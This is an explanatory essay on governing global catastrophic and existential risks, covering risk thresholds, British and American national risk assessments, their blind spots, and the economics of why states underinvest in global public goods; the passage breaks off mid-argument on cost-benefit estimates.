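# From national to global risk governance: the arguments, the obstacles and the institutions

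## What makes a risk national or global?

Risk governance is the set of rules, bodies and habits by which societies identify, assess, reduce and respond to dangers. Most of it is national. A government ranks the dangers to its own territory, pays for its own flood walls and hospitals, and takes the blame at home when they fail. This works well enough for most hazards. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, keep a catalogue of 302 hazards. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) surveyed specialists about that catalogue and could identify only ten entries that might escalate into a worldwide catastrophe, including deadly pandemics and nuclear weapons. They added climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) as processes that can make other hazards worse.

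It is much less clear who should anticipate those few hazards, and on whose behalf. This is partly because "global" can describe a disaster's size, its origin, its reach or the cooperation it requires.

### Global catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is one that could plausibly kill a large share of humanity. The usual threshold is 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. Rhodes and Kemp (2024) use that figure in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey of the treaties and bodies that deal with such risks. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, trace it to a 2016 report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues. The number is arbitrary, as Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge, but they use it as shorthand for the scale they have in mind.

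Other authors set different thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, whose book Sundaram and Mani credit with the first definition, chose 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed the death of 25% of the population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, because they wanted a term for disasters without historical precedent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) counts several million deaths as catastrophic.

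The choice of threshold determines which disasters an institution would respond to. COVID-19 killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, enough to pass the lowest of these thresholds and perhaps the 10 million one, but Stauffer and colleagues put its toll at only about 0.1% of humanity. The 1918 influenza killed 5.4% of humanity at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths. No event since at least 1900 would have met a 10% threshold.

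A death toll also doesn't show how widely the harm spread. India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people, so a disaster confined to either country could pass the 10% mark. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* treats geographical reach, meaning harm across several continents, separately from the number of people affected.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most authors treat it as the extreme end of global catastrophic risk. The wording derives from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), argues that a definition limited to extinction would be too narrow. A nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level, with no technological civilisation ever emerging again, or a totalitarian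 regime might take permanent control of the world. People in the field worry about both outcomes, even though humanity would survive.

The wider definition is harder to apply. Greaves points out that nobody living just after such a takeover could be certain it was permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly notes that a loss may be temporary in one setting and permanent in another. It describes outcomes by biological survival, the capacity of civilisation and meaningful human agency, but does not put these on a common scale. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that a literature search found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe. A public body can estimate deaths and compare them with the 10% threshold, but to assess lost prospects it has to rely on judgement and on some view of what a good future would contain.

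### Three senses of "global"

How bad an outcome would be does not settle who ought to do something about it. That depends on where the causes of the risk lie, where its harm would fall, and whose action would reduce it. It is easy to run these together. *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks*, for instance, passes in one step from the wide reach of the harm to the conclusion that no single country can protect its citizens. Often that is right. It does not hold for every hazard:

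| Hazard | Where the causes lie | Where the harm falls | Whose action reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | One fault zone | Usually one country, sometimes a region | The state concerned |
| Large asteroid | Outside every country | Everywhere | Any state able to deflect it |
| Pandemic | One place at first, then every country with an outbreak | Everywhere | Nearly every state |
| Nuclear war | Nine nuclear-armed states | The warring states, then everyone who depends on the world's harvests | The same nine states |
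| AI system released in one country | One developer and the government above it | Wherever the system or its effects spread | That government, and any other whose developers could build an equivalent |

Earthquakes are the clearest example of a national risk, because building codes and drills are the responsibility of the country on the fault. Even so, the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake sent a tsunami to the coasts of more than a dozen countries. Sundaram and Mani describe research on volcanic "pinch points", where even an eruption well below the largest size could do worldwide damage because shipping lanes and submarine cables crowd together near volcanoes. Where the harm falls depends on the hazard and on what people have built in its path.

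A large asteroid impact would cause global harm, but preventing it may not require global action. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that an impact would directly cool the whole planet if the asteroid were at least about one kilometre across. Objects between 140 metres and one kilometre would devastate a region and might have global effects indirectly. One state with a capable space agency could in principle deflect the object, and NASA tried the method on a small asteroid in 2022. Other states would be protected without contributing, which makes deflection an example of what economists call a global public good.

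A pandemic is global in all three senses once it is under way. The outbreak starts in one place, but each country that fails to contain it becomes a source of infection for the rest, so every country has a stake in the quality of the others' disease surveillance.

Many of the people who would suffer in a nuclear war have no part in deciding whether it happens. The United States and Russia hold well over 90% of the world's nuclear weapons. Sundaram and Mani note that even in NATO, which has a joint planning group for nuclear matters, national governments decide whether to release the weapons. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the war. Those countries can store food and join the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but none of the 68 states that had joined by November 2022 is nuclear-armed. Reducing the risk of nuclear war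 requires joint restraint by a handful of governments, and other countries can only press them for it.

The AI system is the hardest of the five to classify as national or global. The risk may come from a single company, whose government could in principle stop the release. After a release, software can cross borders as fast as people can download it, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. While only one country has developers who could build such a system, the case resembles the asteroid, because action by one government protects everyone. Once several countries have such developers, restraint by one government may do little more than delay the risk.

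### Four tasks, and which of them look ahead

Governing any of these risks involves four tasks. Assessing means working out what could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Warning means telling the people who can act, early enough for them to do so. Preventing means making the event less likely, and responding means limiting the damage once it has begun.

Anticipatory risk work consists of assessing risks and warning about them before harm occurs. Some writers also count prevention as anticipatory. The Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, for example, quotes with approval a call for institutions that can "sense early warnings, act before certainty". The narrower meaning is more useful for comparing institutions, because prevention requires very different powers from assessment and warning. A committee of scientists with access to data can assess and warn,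 but prevention usually requires a government, an army or a company to change what it is doing.

The world's coverage of asteroid risk is uneven. In a 2019 survey, Rhodes and Kemp found good coverage of detection, monitoring, early warning and research on deflection. Preparation for an actual impact was thin, and specialists left most of it to general disaster agencies. That gap extends beyond asteroids, since a supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear war would have a similar aftermath, with a colder climate and wrecked infrastructure. Across all the hazards they surveyed, Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them.

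### Where an international body gets its powers

Sovereignty is a state's legal right to decide matters within its own territory and to follow only the rules it has accepted. No world legislature has authority over states, so an international body's powers come, directly or indirectly, from their consent. States give this consent in four main ways.

The most familiar form of global risk governance is a treaty. States that ratify one take on its duties, and the treaty can create an organisation to check on them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which in 2019 had around 500 staff, an annual budget of about €70 million and a system of inspections. The convention that bans biological weapons has no such organisation, and Rhodes and Kemp counted only a support unit of three people and no means of verification, after negotiations on one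 failed in the early 2000s. Both conventions prohibit a whole class of weapons, and the difference comes from what the member states were willing to sign, not from how dangerous the weapons are. A treaty binds only the states that join it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons.

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, can pass a resolution to set up a committee or an office and assign it work. Its requests to states are, with few exceptions, only recommendations. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which is central to the arrangements for asteroids, was set up this way and sends its recommendations to the Assembly for approval. A body that only assesses risks and issues warnings may need no legal basis beyond such a resolution.

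The 15-member Security Council can go further, because the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out its decisions, including states that had no vote on them. In Resolution 1540, of 2004, the Council required all states to act against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, whichever treaties they had signed. But any one of the five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, can veto a decision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only these five as nuclear-weapon states. Sundaram and Mani observe that the Council has enforced that treaty only against the spread of weapons, and never to make the five disarm as the treaty commits them to do.

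States and agencies can also agree to cooperate without legal obligations. Space agencies and observatories do much of the daily work on asteroids this way, sharing data through networks. Such cooperation is quick to set up and doesn't infringe on any state's sovereignty, but it lasts only as long as the participants want it to. Rhodes and Kemp worry about what would happen if a major partner withdrew.

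Real organisations mix these sources of power. The International Health Regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO) are legally binding and require states to notify the WHO of certain outbreaks. But the recommendations that follow when its director-general declares an international emergency are not binding. Sundaram and Mani write that countries acted more or less independently during COVID-19.

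### Global perspective and global authority

A global perspective means counting harm to everyone, whichever country they live in. People can accept this perspective and still reject global authority, meaning a body that can compel states. Several of the disputes about global risk depend on this distinction.

A single government can adopt the perspective without any new institution, by asking how many people abroad its own weapons, laboratories or companies might kill and giving those deaths weight in its decisions. National risk registers, in which governments rank the dangers to their own countries, could add a column for these deaths now without any transfer of sovereignty. Global governance in its usual sense does not imply compulsion either. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Governance* defines it as the institutions, rules, norms and procedures that enable cooperation across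 borders.

An institution can also have global authority without a global perspective. The Security Council can bind all 193 UN member states, but its voting rules don't require permanent members to weigh harm to foreigners equally with harm to their own citizens. Its silence on the disarmament of those members is therefore to be expected.

Even if foreign lives matter as much as domestic ones, it does not follow that any world body should overrule a government. That conclusion also depends on states failing to act on what they know unless somebody compels them. Such a failure seems unlikely for asteroids, because a capable state has every reason to protect itself and would protect others in doing so. It seems much more likely for nuclear weapons, since the governments concerned have understood for decades what their arsenals could do. Fear of an overbearing world authority is a reason to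 be careful about who gets the power to prevent and punish, but it is a poor reason to oppose an office that only assesses dangers and publishes warnings, unless such an office tends to acquire further powers over time.

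## What do national risk assessments leave out?

A national risk assessment is a government's ranking of the dangers to its own country. It helps departments decide what to stockpile and which emergencies to rehearse, and many governments publish part of it as a risk register. If the assessment leaves out a danger, ministers may still worry about it, but probably no department will have the job of preparing for it.

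### How the United Kingdom compiles its register

The Cambridge researchers Recchia and Belfield describe the United Kingdom as a world leader in assessing all kinds of hazard together, so gaps in its method are unlikely to come from neglect. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment.

According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition, officials identify possible risks by consulting experts in government departments, the devolved administrations, universities and industry. A department or other public body then becomes the "owner" of each risk and estimates its likelihood and impact. For the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office included only risks that would have a substantial effect on safety, security or critical systems at a national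 level, which ruled out local dangers. The 2026 edition has 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios.

The owner describes each risk through a "reasonable worst case" scenario. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. An internal account of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), adds that the scenario must rest on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. Without a common rule, one department might submit the mildest version of its risk and another the most severe. In the 2026 pandemic scenario, an unknown pathogen causes symptoms in up to half the population.

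Owners next estimate the chance that the scenario will happen within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious threats such as cyber attacks, which can change much more quickly. The estimate falls into one of five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, or above 25%. Impact also has five levels, from minor to catastrophic. Owners consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, the economy, essential services and the international order, and the most severe consequences determine the score. Panels of experts from inside and outside government challenge the estimates. Each risk then appears on a grid of likelihood against impact. The pandemic scenario has the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%.

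Some risks don't appear on the grid. Officials treat climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving effects of AI as "chronic" risks and analyse them separately, although the officials responsible for sudden risks must show how the chronic ones could make theirs worse. Other risks are secret. The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* leaves out that attack's position on the grid and mentions a separate scenario for a nuclear attack. The government may therefore have studied a danger that is missing from the public register, but outsiders can't check that work.

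### The American assessment of global risks

The United States has gone further, at least in law. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. As codified, the Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of risks to human civilisation. They must look 30 years ahead, estimate likelihood and consequences separately, and list even very unlikely threats. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count as a global catastrophic risk. It limits existential risk to human extinction, the narrow definition that Greaves rejects.

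The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs on its behalf. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, examined six hazards:

| Hazard | Worst consequences | Likelihood | State of the evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Worsens other catastrophic risks; could destabilise society or disempower humanity | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |
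| Asteroid or comet | Global devastation, possibly extinction | An object about 3 km across every 10 million years or so | Geological record and observations of the sky | Steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones, possibly extinction | Estimates for this century range from negligible to above 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
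| Climate change | Death, disruption, damaged ecosystems and slower growth | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Rising |
| Pandemic | Mass illness and death, with economic and social disruption | No single figure | Strong that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens | Rising |
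| Supervolcano | Damage to ecosystems, then social instability and deaths | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that such eruptions occur; poor on when, where and with what global effects | Steady or falling |

The figures are most reliable for asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are also the two hazards whose risk isn't rising. The other four depend heavily on human decisions, which are hard to predict from past frequencies. The range for nuclear war would cover every likelihood band on the British grid. Congress had asked for an estimate of the cumulative risk, but Willis and colleagues explain in their report why they do not focus on probabilities.

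The report recommends drawing up plans where adequate evidence supports the assessment. This is reasonable advice about spending, but agencies that followed it alone would research engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI systems without planning for them. The report also advises governments to adapt their planning to uncertainties that research can't resolve, but it leaves agencies to work out how.

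Congress set a deadline of December 2023 for the assessment, but it was published around the end of October 2024, according to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke 2024). The law requires a new one only every ten years, so the next is due in December 2033. That is a long interval for AI, where the evidence was among the thinnest and the technology changes fastest.

Besides the assessment, the U.S. Code requires the department to add a catastrophe strategy to each of the federal government's main emergency plans, and requires FEMA to test the strategy in an exercise within a year. Planners must assume that infrastructure has failed, that state and local governments are largely inoperable and that the armed forces can't help much. The duty remained in force in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Enhanced catastrophic incident annex*, but the Act gives the Secretary no new authority except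 to coordinate the assessments and reports.

FEMA's future is uncertain. NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026) lists the recommendations of a council appointed by President Trump. They include new standards for catastrophic planning, but the first is that state, local, tribal and territorial governments should lead disaster response, with the federal government in support. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (2026) finds the same theme in bills before Congress. State leadership may work for a hurricane, but it is hard to combine with a strategy that assumes state governments have collapsed.

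### How global catastrophes drop out

Most countries have no law like the American one. In a 2023 *Risk Analysis* study, New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson examined five national risk assessments and found few if any global catastrophic or existential risks in them. Kevin Kohler found the same in the nine assessments he examined for *National Risk Assessments of Cross-Border Risks*, also from 2023. Norway's assessment notes in one sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the earth by several degrees, but it leaves out the global consequences.

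Boyd and Wilson also tested how far a ranking depends on its assumptions. They invented six risks with different probabilities and death tolls, then ranked them by expected deaths (the death toll multiplied by the probability of the event). They varied the scenario (a challenging case or the worst case), the period (one year or 50), the decision rule and the discount rate (zero or 3%). At 3%, a death 50 years from now counts for less than a quarter of a death today. The order of the risks changed in seven of eight analyses. Because the risks were invented, the exercise can't measure how often real registers get the order wrong, but it shows that the order depends partly on choices that most readers of a register never see.

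The time horizon is one of those choices. A five-year period suits decisions about generators and hospital beds, but it makes rare disasters look negligible even when they are fairly likely within the lifetime of a child born today. Recchia and Belfield add that many extreme risks could take decades to arise, much longer than the usual political timescale.

Rules about likelihood can also exclude rare events. Many governments leave out low-probability hazards altogether. The British method keeps some of them but removes the extreme versions when the risk's owner writes the scenario, and the UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) does the same for diseases. Extremes matter because they can account for most of the deaths. Boyd and Wilson calculate that even the official toll of COVID-19 makes up 95% of this century's disaster deaths. The lowest likelihood band on the British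 grid is also very wide. Over five years, the chance of a supereruption is about one in 3,000 and that of a three-kilometre asteroid impact is about one in two million, but both would go in the same box.

Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well, which officials might give as a reason for omitting these risks, but the same is true of hazards already in the registers. Switzerland put the yearly chance of a severe solar storm at one in 80 in 2015 and one in 1,700 in 2020, and kept the storm in its assessment. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Sam Hilton told the British Parliament that the national assessment did not sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. His evidence was limited to twelve interviews with civil servants and a review of the country's preparation for COVID-19, but his finding agrees with the published method.

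National assessments leave out harm to foreigners for a simpler reason. The British register covers risks that may directly affect the country and its interests, and most other governments define the task in much the same way. One of the Cabinet Office's entries, *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK*, describes a government that launches its nuclear weapons because it wrongly believes an attack is imminent. On the 2026 grid this has the second-highest impact score and a likelihood of 1–5%, which puts it in the same box as heatwaves and river flooding. That score might be fair for Britain if the strike were limited and far away, but it would reflect very little of the harm to people in the area hit.

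The impact scale also has a ceiling. In Britain, a national power outage and a pandemic both score five, the maximum. Kohler found that COVID-19 exceeded the most severe pandemic scenario in most national assessments, and that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top categories that roughly matched its size. Even on those two scales, a much worse pandemic would get the same score as COVID-19. Boyd and Wilson tried the Swiss method in a workshop on nuclear winter, the cooling caused by smoke from a nuclear war. They judged the method's upper categories seriously inadequate for a country that had taken no part in the war. Two of their hypothetical risks appeared close together near the top corner of a grid, although one had 20 times the expected deaths of the other.

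Finally, a list of separate hazards can miss what they have in common. The British guide does describe how a power cut would disrupt water, communications and transport, and the government keeps some general capabilities for any emergency. But cascading failures that begin abroad are harder to include. *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025) criticises a draft briefing on long-term hazards, released by the New Zealand government in August 2025, for concentrating on familiar local disasters such as earthquakes and floods. In Boyd and Wilson's research on a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere, the main dangers to New Zealand were a long breakdown in trade, which would cut off fuel for farm machinery, and a colder climate, which would reduce harvests.

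They think almost any global catastrophe would cause trade to collapse. An assessment that assigns each hazard to a separate owner may therefore list a dozen possible causes of that collapse but make no one responsible for the collapse itself. ITU's *When digital systems fail* (2026) describes a similar problem in phones, payments and hospital records, which depend on one another more than most users realise. Britain added an entry for "digital resilience failure" this year.

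### A large eruption on the British grid

Assessments of volcanic risk have several of these faults. *Volcanic eruption*, from the Cabinet Office's 2023 register, describes an ash cloud that drifts into British airspace and severely but temporarily disrupts flights. Kohler cites a British probability of 5–25%. The Swiss figure for a volcano affecting Switzerland was one in 70,000. The two governments were estimating different events, both local.

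Neither assessment mentions an eruption like that of Indonesia's Tambora in 1815. Harvests failed in Europe and North America the following year. Boyd and Wilson put the yearly chance of an eruption of that class somewhere in the world at about one in 625, and say it could devastate global agriculture.

If that chance stays constant, the probability of a Tambora-sized eruption is 0.8% over five years, which would put it in the second-lowest band on the British grid. Over the 30 years of the American Act, the probability is 4.7%, one band higher. Over a century it is about 15%, which would put the eruption in the same band as a pandemic.

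The impact score would depend on which effects the assessor counted. If the assessor counted only ash over British airports, the eruption would get a middling score at most, because most of the ash would never reach them. If the assessor included failed harvests and the price of imported food, it might well score five, the same as the power outage. If the eruption caused a million deaths from hunger worldwide, that would be 1,600 expected deaths a year, but almost all of them would be outside Britain and so wouldn't count towards the score. A reader who saw only the box the eruption was placed in couldn't work out which effects the assessor had counted or how many deaths were expected abroad.

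Boyd and Wilson would replace the grid with a list of risks ranked by expected harm, with the scenario, period and discount rate stated openly. They argue that several existential risks would then rank above everything that national assessments usually contain, even over a single year and counting only people now alive. In a country of 70 million people, for example, a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of human extinction means 700 expected deaths a year, and a one-in-10-million chance means seven. The ranking depends on a probability that nobody can check against past cases, as they largely concede, so their method gives stronger support for including these risks in the assessment than for ranking them in any particular place.

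### What a country can mend alone

A government can correct all of these faults of method on its own. It can lengthen the time horizon, add levels to the scale, assess the loss of trade as a risk in itself and count deaths abroad. The European Commission already recommends that national assessments look 25 to 35 years ahead and include any risk, however rare, whose likely impact exceeds 0.6% of national income. The American Act uses a similar horizon. Finland's parliament has a Committee for the Future that comments on legislation with long-term effects, and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures looks for emerging dangers. For New Zealand, Boyd and Wilson suggest a parliamentary commissioner for catastrophic risk, who could criticise the government from outside.

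Britain revises its register regularly, and in 2026 it was preparing a review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, its main law on emergencies (UK Government, 2026). But many changes to the register have followed actual emergencies. The minister Anderson (2025) told Parliament in *Solar Events* that severe space weather entered the register in 2012 because of lessons from the Icelandic eruptions of 2010. The new entry on digital failure builds on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and the latest power-cut scenario uses evidence from the Spanish and Portuguese blackout of 2025. Learning from past events works well for disasters that recur on a modest scale, but it can't work for one that has never happened and might leave nobody able to update the register.

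So the reply is right about what governments could do, and the examples show that some have started. There is much less evidence that better assessments have made countries better prepared, and even in the United States the clearest product of the 2022 Act so far is a report.

### What a better national assessment would still miss

Even if every government adopted the best of these methods, each would still be assessing dangers to its own country, and no one would be responsible for the dangers it creates for others. Britain's register has an entry for nuclear miscalculation "not involving the UK", although Britain is a nuclear-armed state. An official in New Zealand could reasonably want to know how likely a British mistake is, but the people best able to answer work in London on a classified assessment of risks to Britain.

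National assessments also wouldn't add up to a global one. Governments keep the most sensitive parts secret, and they measure different events on different scales, as the British and Swiss assessments of volcanoes show. Some countries have no assessment, so their people, who could make up many of the dead in a global famine, might not be counted in anyone's figures.

The plans based on the assessments also depend on one another. The American strategy must include partnerships with allied nations for relief goods and services. Boyd and Wilson advise New Zealand to diversify its trading partners and to cooperate with Australia on making vaccines. Such arrangements work well when disaster strikes one partner at a time. After a nuclear war or a Tambora-sized eruption, all the partners could run short of food and fuel at once, and several governments might be counting on the same shipments. Someone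 would have to compare many countries' plans to discover this in advance, and no national assessor is responsible for doing so.

Even a government that saw the whole danger might not pay to reduce it. As Recchia and Belfield observe, the country that acts bears the costs immediately while the benefits spread across the world, so each government is tempted to wait for another to go first.

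## Why do states acting alone do too little about global risks?

States are tempted to let another country go first because a state that acts may pay the full cost but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a measure against some catastrophe would bring the world a benefit B at a cost C. A state that receives a share s of the benefit, has to pay the full cost and counts only its own gains will act only if sB > C. The world gains whenever B > C, which is a much easier condition to meet.

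Suppose a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, a little less than a year of its economic output. A measure that cuts its yearly chance by 0.05 percentage points is worth $50 billion a year. If the measure costs $10 billion a year, a state that receives 26% of the benefit gains $13 billion and has good reason to pay for it alone, but a state that receives 4% gains only $2 billion and does not. If the measure costs $20 billion a year, no state acts, because none receives the 40% of the benefit needed to cover the cost, even though the world as a whole would gain two and a half times what the measure costs.

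The United States could be either of the two states in the example. It produces about 26% of the world's output but has 4% of the world's people, so its share of a disaster's losses depends on whether they are proportional to wealth or population.

Dividing both sides of the test by sC gives B/C > 1/s. A state with 26% of the benefit will pay only for measures that return at least $3.85 to the world for every dollar spent, and a state with 4% requires $25. Very cheap precautions can still pass the test, but measures with good but unspectacular returns fail it.

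A state that passes the test won't necessarily act either. If two states each had 26% of the benefit, each would come out $3 billion ahead by paying the $10 billion alone and $13 billion ahead if the other paid, so both might wait. But states can also share costs, and any group with more than 40% of the benefit could split the $20 billion bill so that every member gained. European governments did something similar for particle physics when they founded the CERN laboratory under a 1953 treaty.

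Within a country, the government solves this problem by taxing everyone. In a chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006), the economist Scott Barrett points out that no one can do the same to states, and that the United Nations has no power to tax. He doesn't conclude that states should give up their sovereignty, because a world government would also favour some peoples over others. He asks which global public goods states will supply voluntarily, and finds that the answer depends heavily on the type of good.

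### Barrett's types of global public good

Some goods need only a single best effort, such as deflecting an asteroid, where a second successful mission would add nothing. Barrett's example is polio vaccines, which Americans developed for American children and the whole world then used. States usually supply such goods if at least one rich country has a large enough stake. If the people at risk are poor, they may wait a long time for help. Barrett cites an estimate that only 10% of global research funds in 2000 went to the diseases responsible for 90% of the burden on the world's poorest people.

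For other goods, the result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so every country's cuts help. Each country has a reason to make the cheapest cuts for its own benefit, but it stops when the next cut would cost the country more than it would gain, long before the point that would be best for the world. Stricter rules may also raise costs for its factories and push some production to countries with weaker rules, where emissions then rise.

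With a weakest-link good, the country that contributes least determines how much every country gets. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* uses the standard example, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave in 1983, of an island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Stopping a dangerous pathogen at its source is similar. If twenty countries each have a 95% chance of containing an outbreak, and all twenty must succeed, the chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36%. This assumes that one country's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

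In the same example, money may do the most good in the country most likely to fail. If one of the twenty had only a 50% chance of success, the overall chance would be 19%. Raising that country to 95% would add 17 percentage points, while raising one of the others from 95% to 100% would add just one. A rich country could therefore gain more from paying for a poor neighbour's laboratories than from improving its own. Governments often prepare for failure instead. Barrett expects them to spend too little on preventing a bioterrorist attack, because they can't rely on others to prevent one, and more on stockpiling vaccines for themselves.

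States may contribute too little to a global effort even when the benefits far exceed the costs, as happened with smallpox eradication, which required eliminating the disease in every country. International assistance totalled $98 million over about ten years. Eradication saved the United States alone about $150 million a year, mostly because it could stop vaccinating, so it could have paid for all the international assistance and recovered the money within eight months. Yet Barrett describes the voluntary contributions as miserly, and according to its official history, the campaign nearly failed.

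Mutual restraint, where states have to agree on what not to do, is harder still. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) gives it a separate chapter. The ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer is one of the successes. Limits on nuclear arsenals also require mutual restraint, as would a limit on dangerous AI systems. Every state may prefer that all hold back rather than none, but each would most like to keep its own freedom while the others hold back. Game theorists describe an arms race in the same way. The book treats common standards separately, because governments that want the same rules for air traffic control, for example, have little reason to cheat.

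Threats can sustain cooperation between two countries. If the United States and Canada agree to clean up a lake they share, each knows that if it stops, the other will stop too. The threat weakens as the number of countries grows, because withdrawing cooperation punishes everyone, including the country that withdraws it. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, most of the parties carried on without it.

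*Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) uses game theory to identify circumstances in which rational governments would bring about a catastrophe even though all of them would gain by avoiding it. The outcome depends in large part on whether they know the threshold at which catastrophe begins. If everyone knows that the next unit of pollution will trigger it, each country has a strong reason not to emit that unit. But if the threshold could lie anywhere within a wide range, one country's pollution changes the odds only slightly, and each country is tempted to leave the effort to others.

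### When one government misjudges a risk

States can go wrong even when each wants what is best for the world, not just for its own country. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty nations could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, which lowers the temperature for everyone.

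In the model, N agents each estimate the value of a project to the common good. The project is in fact harmful, but each estimate contains a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. An agent goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. If each agent has a probability p of wrongly reaching a positive estimate, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If ten states each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. No agent in the model is selfish or reckless on average, but the project goes ahead whenever the most optimistic one judges it beneficial.

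The 40% figure depends on the ten governments making their mistakes independently, but their advisers read the same journals and may share the same blind spots. If the ten only ever made the mistake together, the chance would be 5%. The true figure for a given technology probably lies between the two, and it rises as more countries acquire the technology.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, discount their own enthusiasm because everyone else has declined, or accept the result of a vote. If ten states each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving the project, the chance that six or more would do so is about three in a million. Requiring unanimity would create the opposite problem, because a single mistaken pessimist could block a useful project. If each of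 the Security Council's five permanent members had an independent 5% chance of misjudging a good proposal as harmful, at least one would veto it 23% of the time.

History offers a serious objection, since many advances came from dissidents whom their contemporaries wanted to stop. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on a concession in the original article that universal conformity might not have improved the historical record. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies had so many other pressures towards obedience that some extra unilateralism could have done good.

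Their answer is plausible but hard to test. The objection is strongest for ideas and disclosures, where others can usually argue back or repair the damage, and much weaker for the release of a pathogen or an attempt to alter the climate. Bostrom's later vulnerable world hypothesis, that some future invention might let a small group devastate civilisation, is a more extreme version of the same worry. Even without such an invention, the curse means a government can give full weight to foreign lives and still do harm by trusting its own judgement.

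### How far national interest reaches

All these arguments explain why states do less than would be best for the world. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think that governments also do far less than would be best even for themselves. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, they apply the cost-benefit rules that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution, and count only American lives.

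They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a far higher threshold than the usual 10% of humanity. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an AI disaster, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for an engineered pandemic. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% over a decade. If everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, an American's chance of dying this way within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

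They compare this with a ten-year programme that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network to look for new pathogens in American waste water, research on AI safety and several steps to lower the risk of nuclear war. They estimate that the programme would cost less than $400 billion and assume it would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. They convert the lives saved into money using the "value of a statistical life", which agencies derive from how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death, or how much extra they demand in wages to accept a slightly higher one. The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for 2021 was $7 million.

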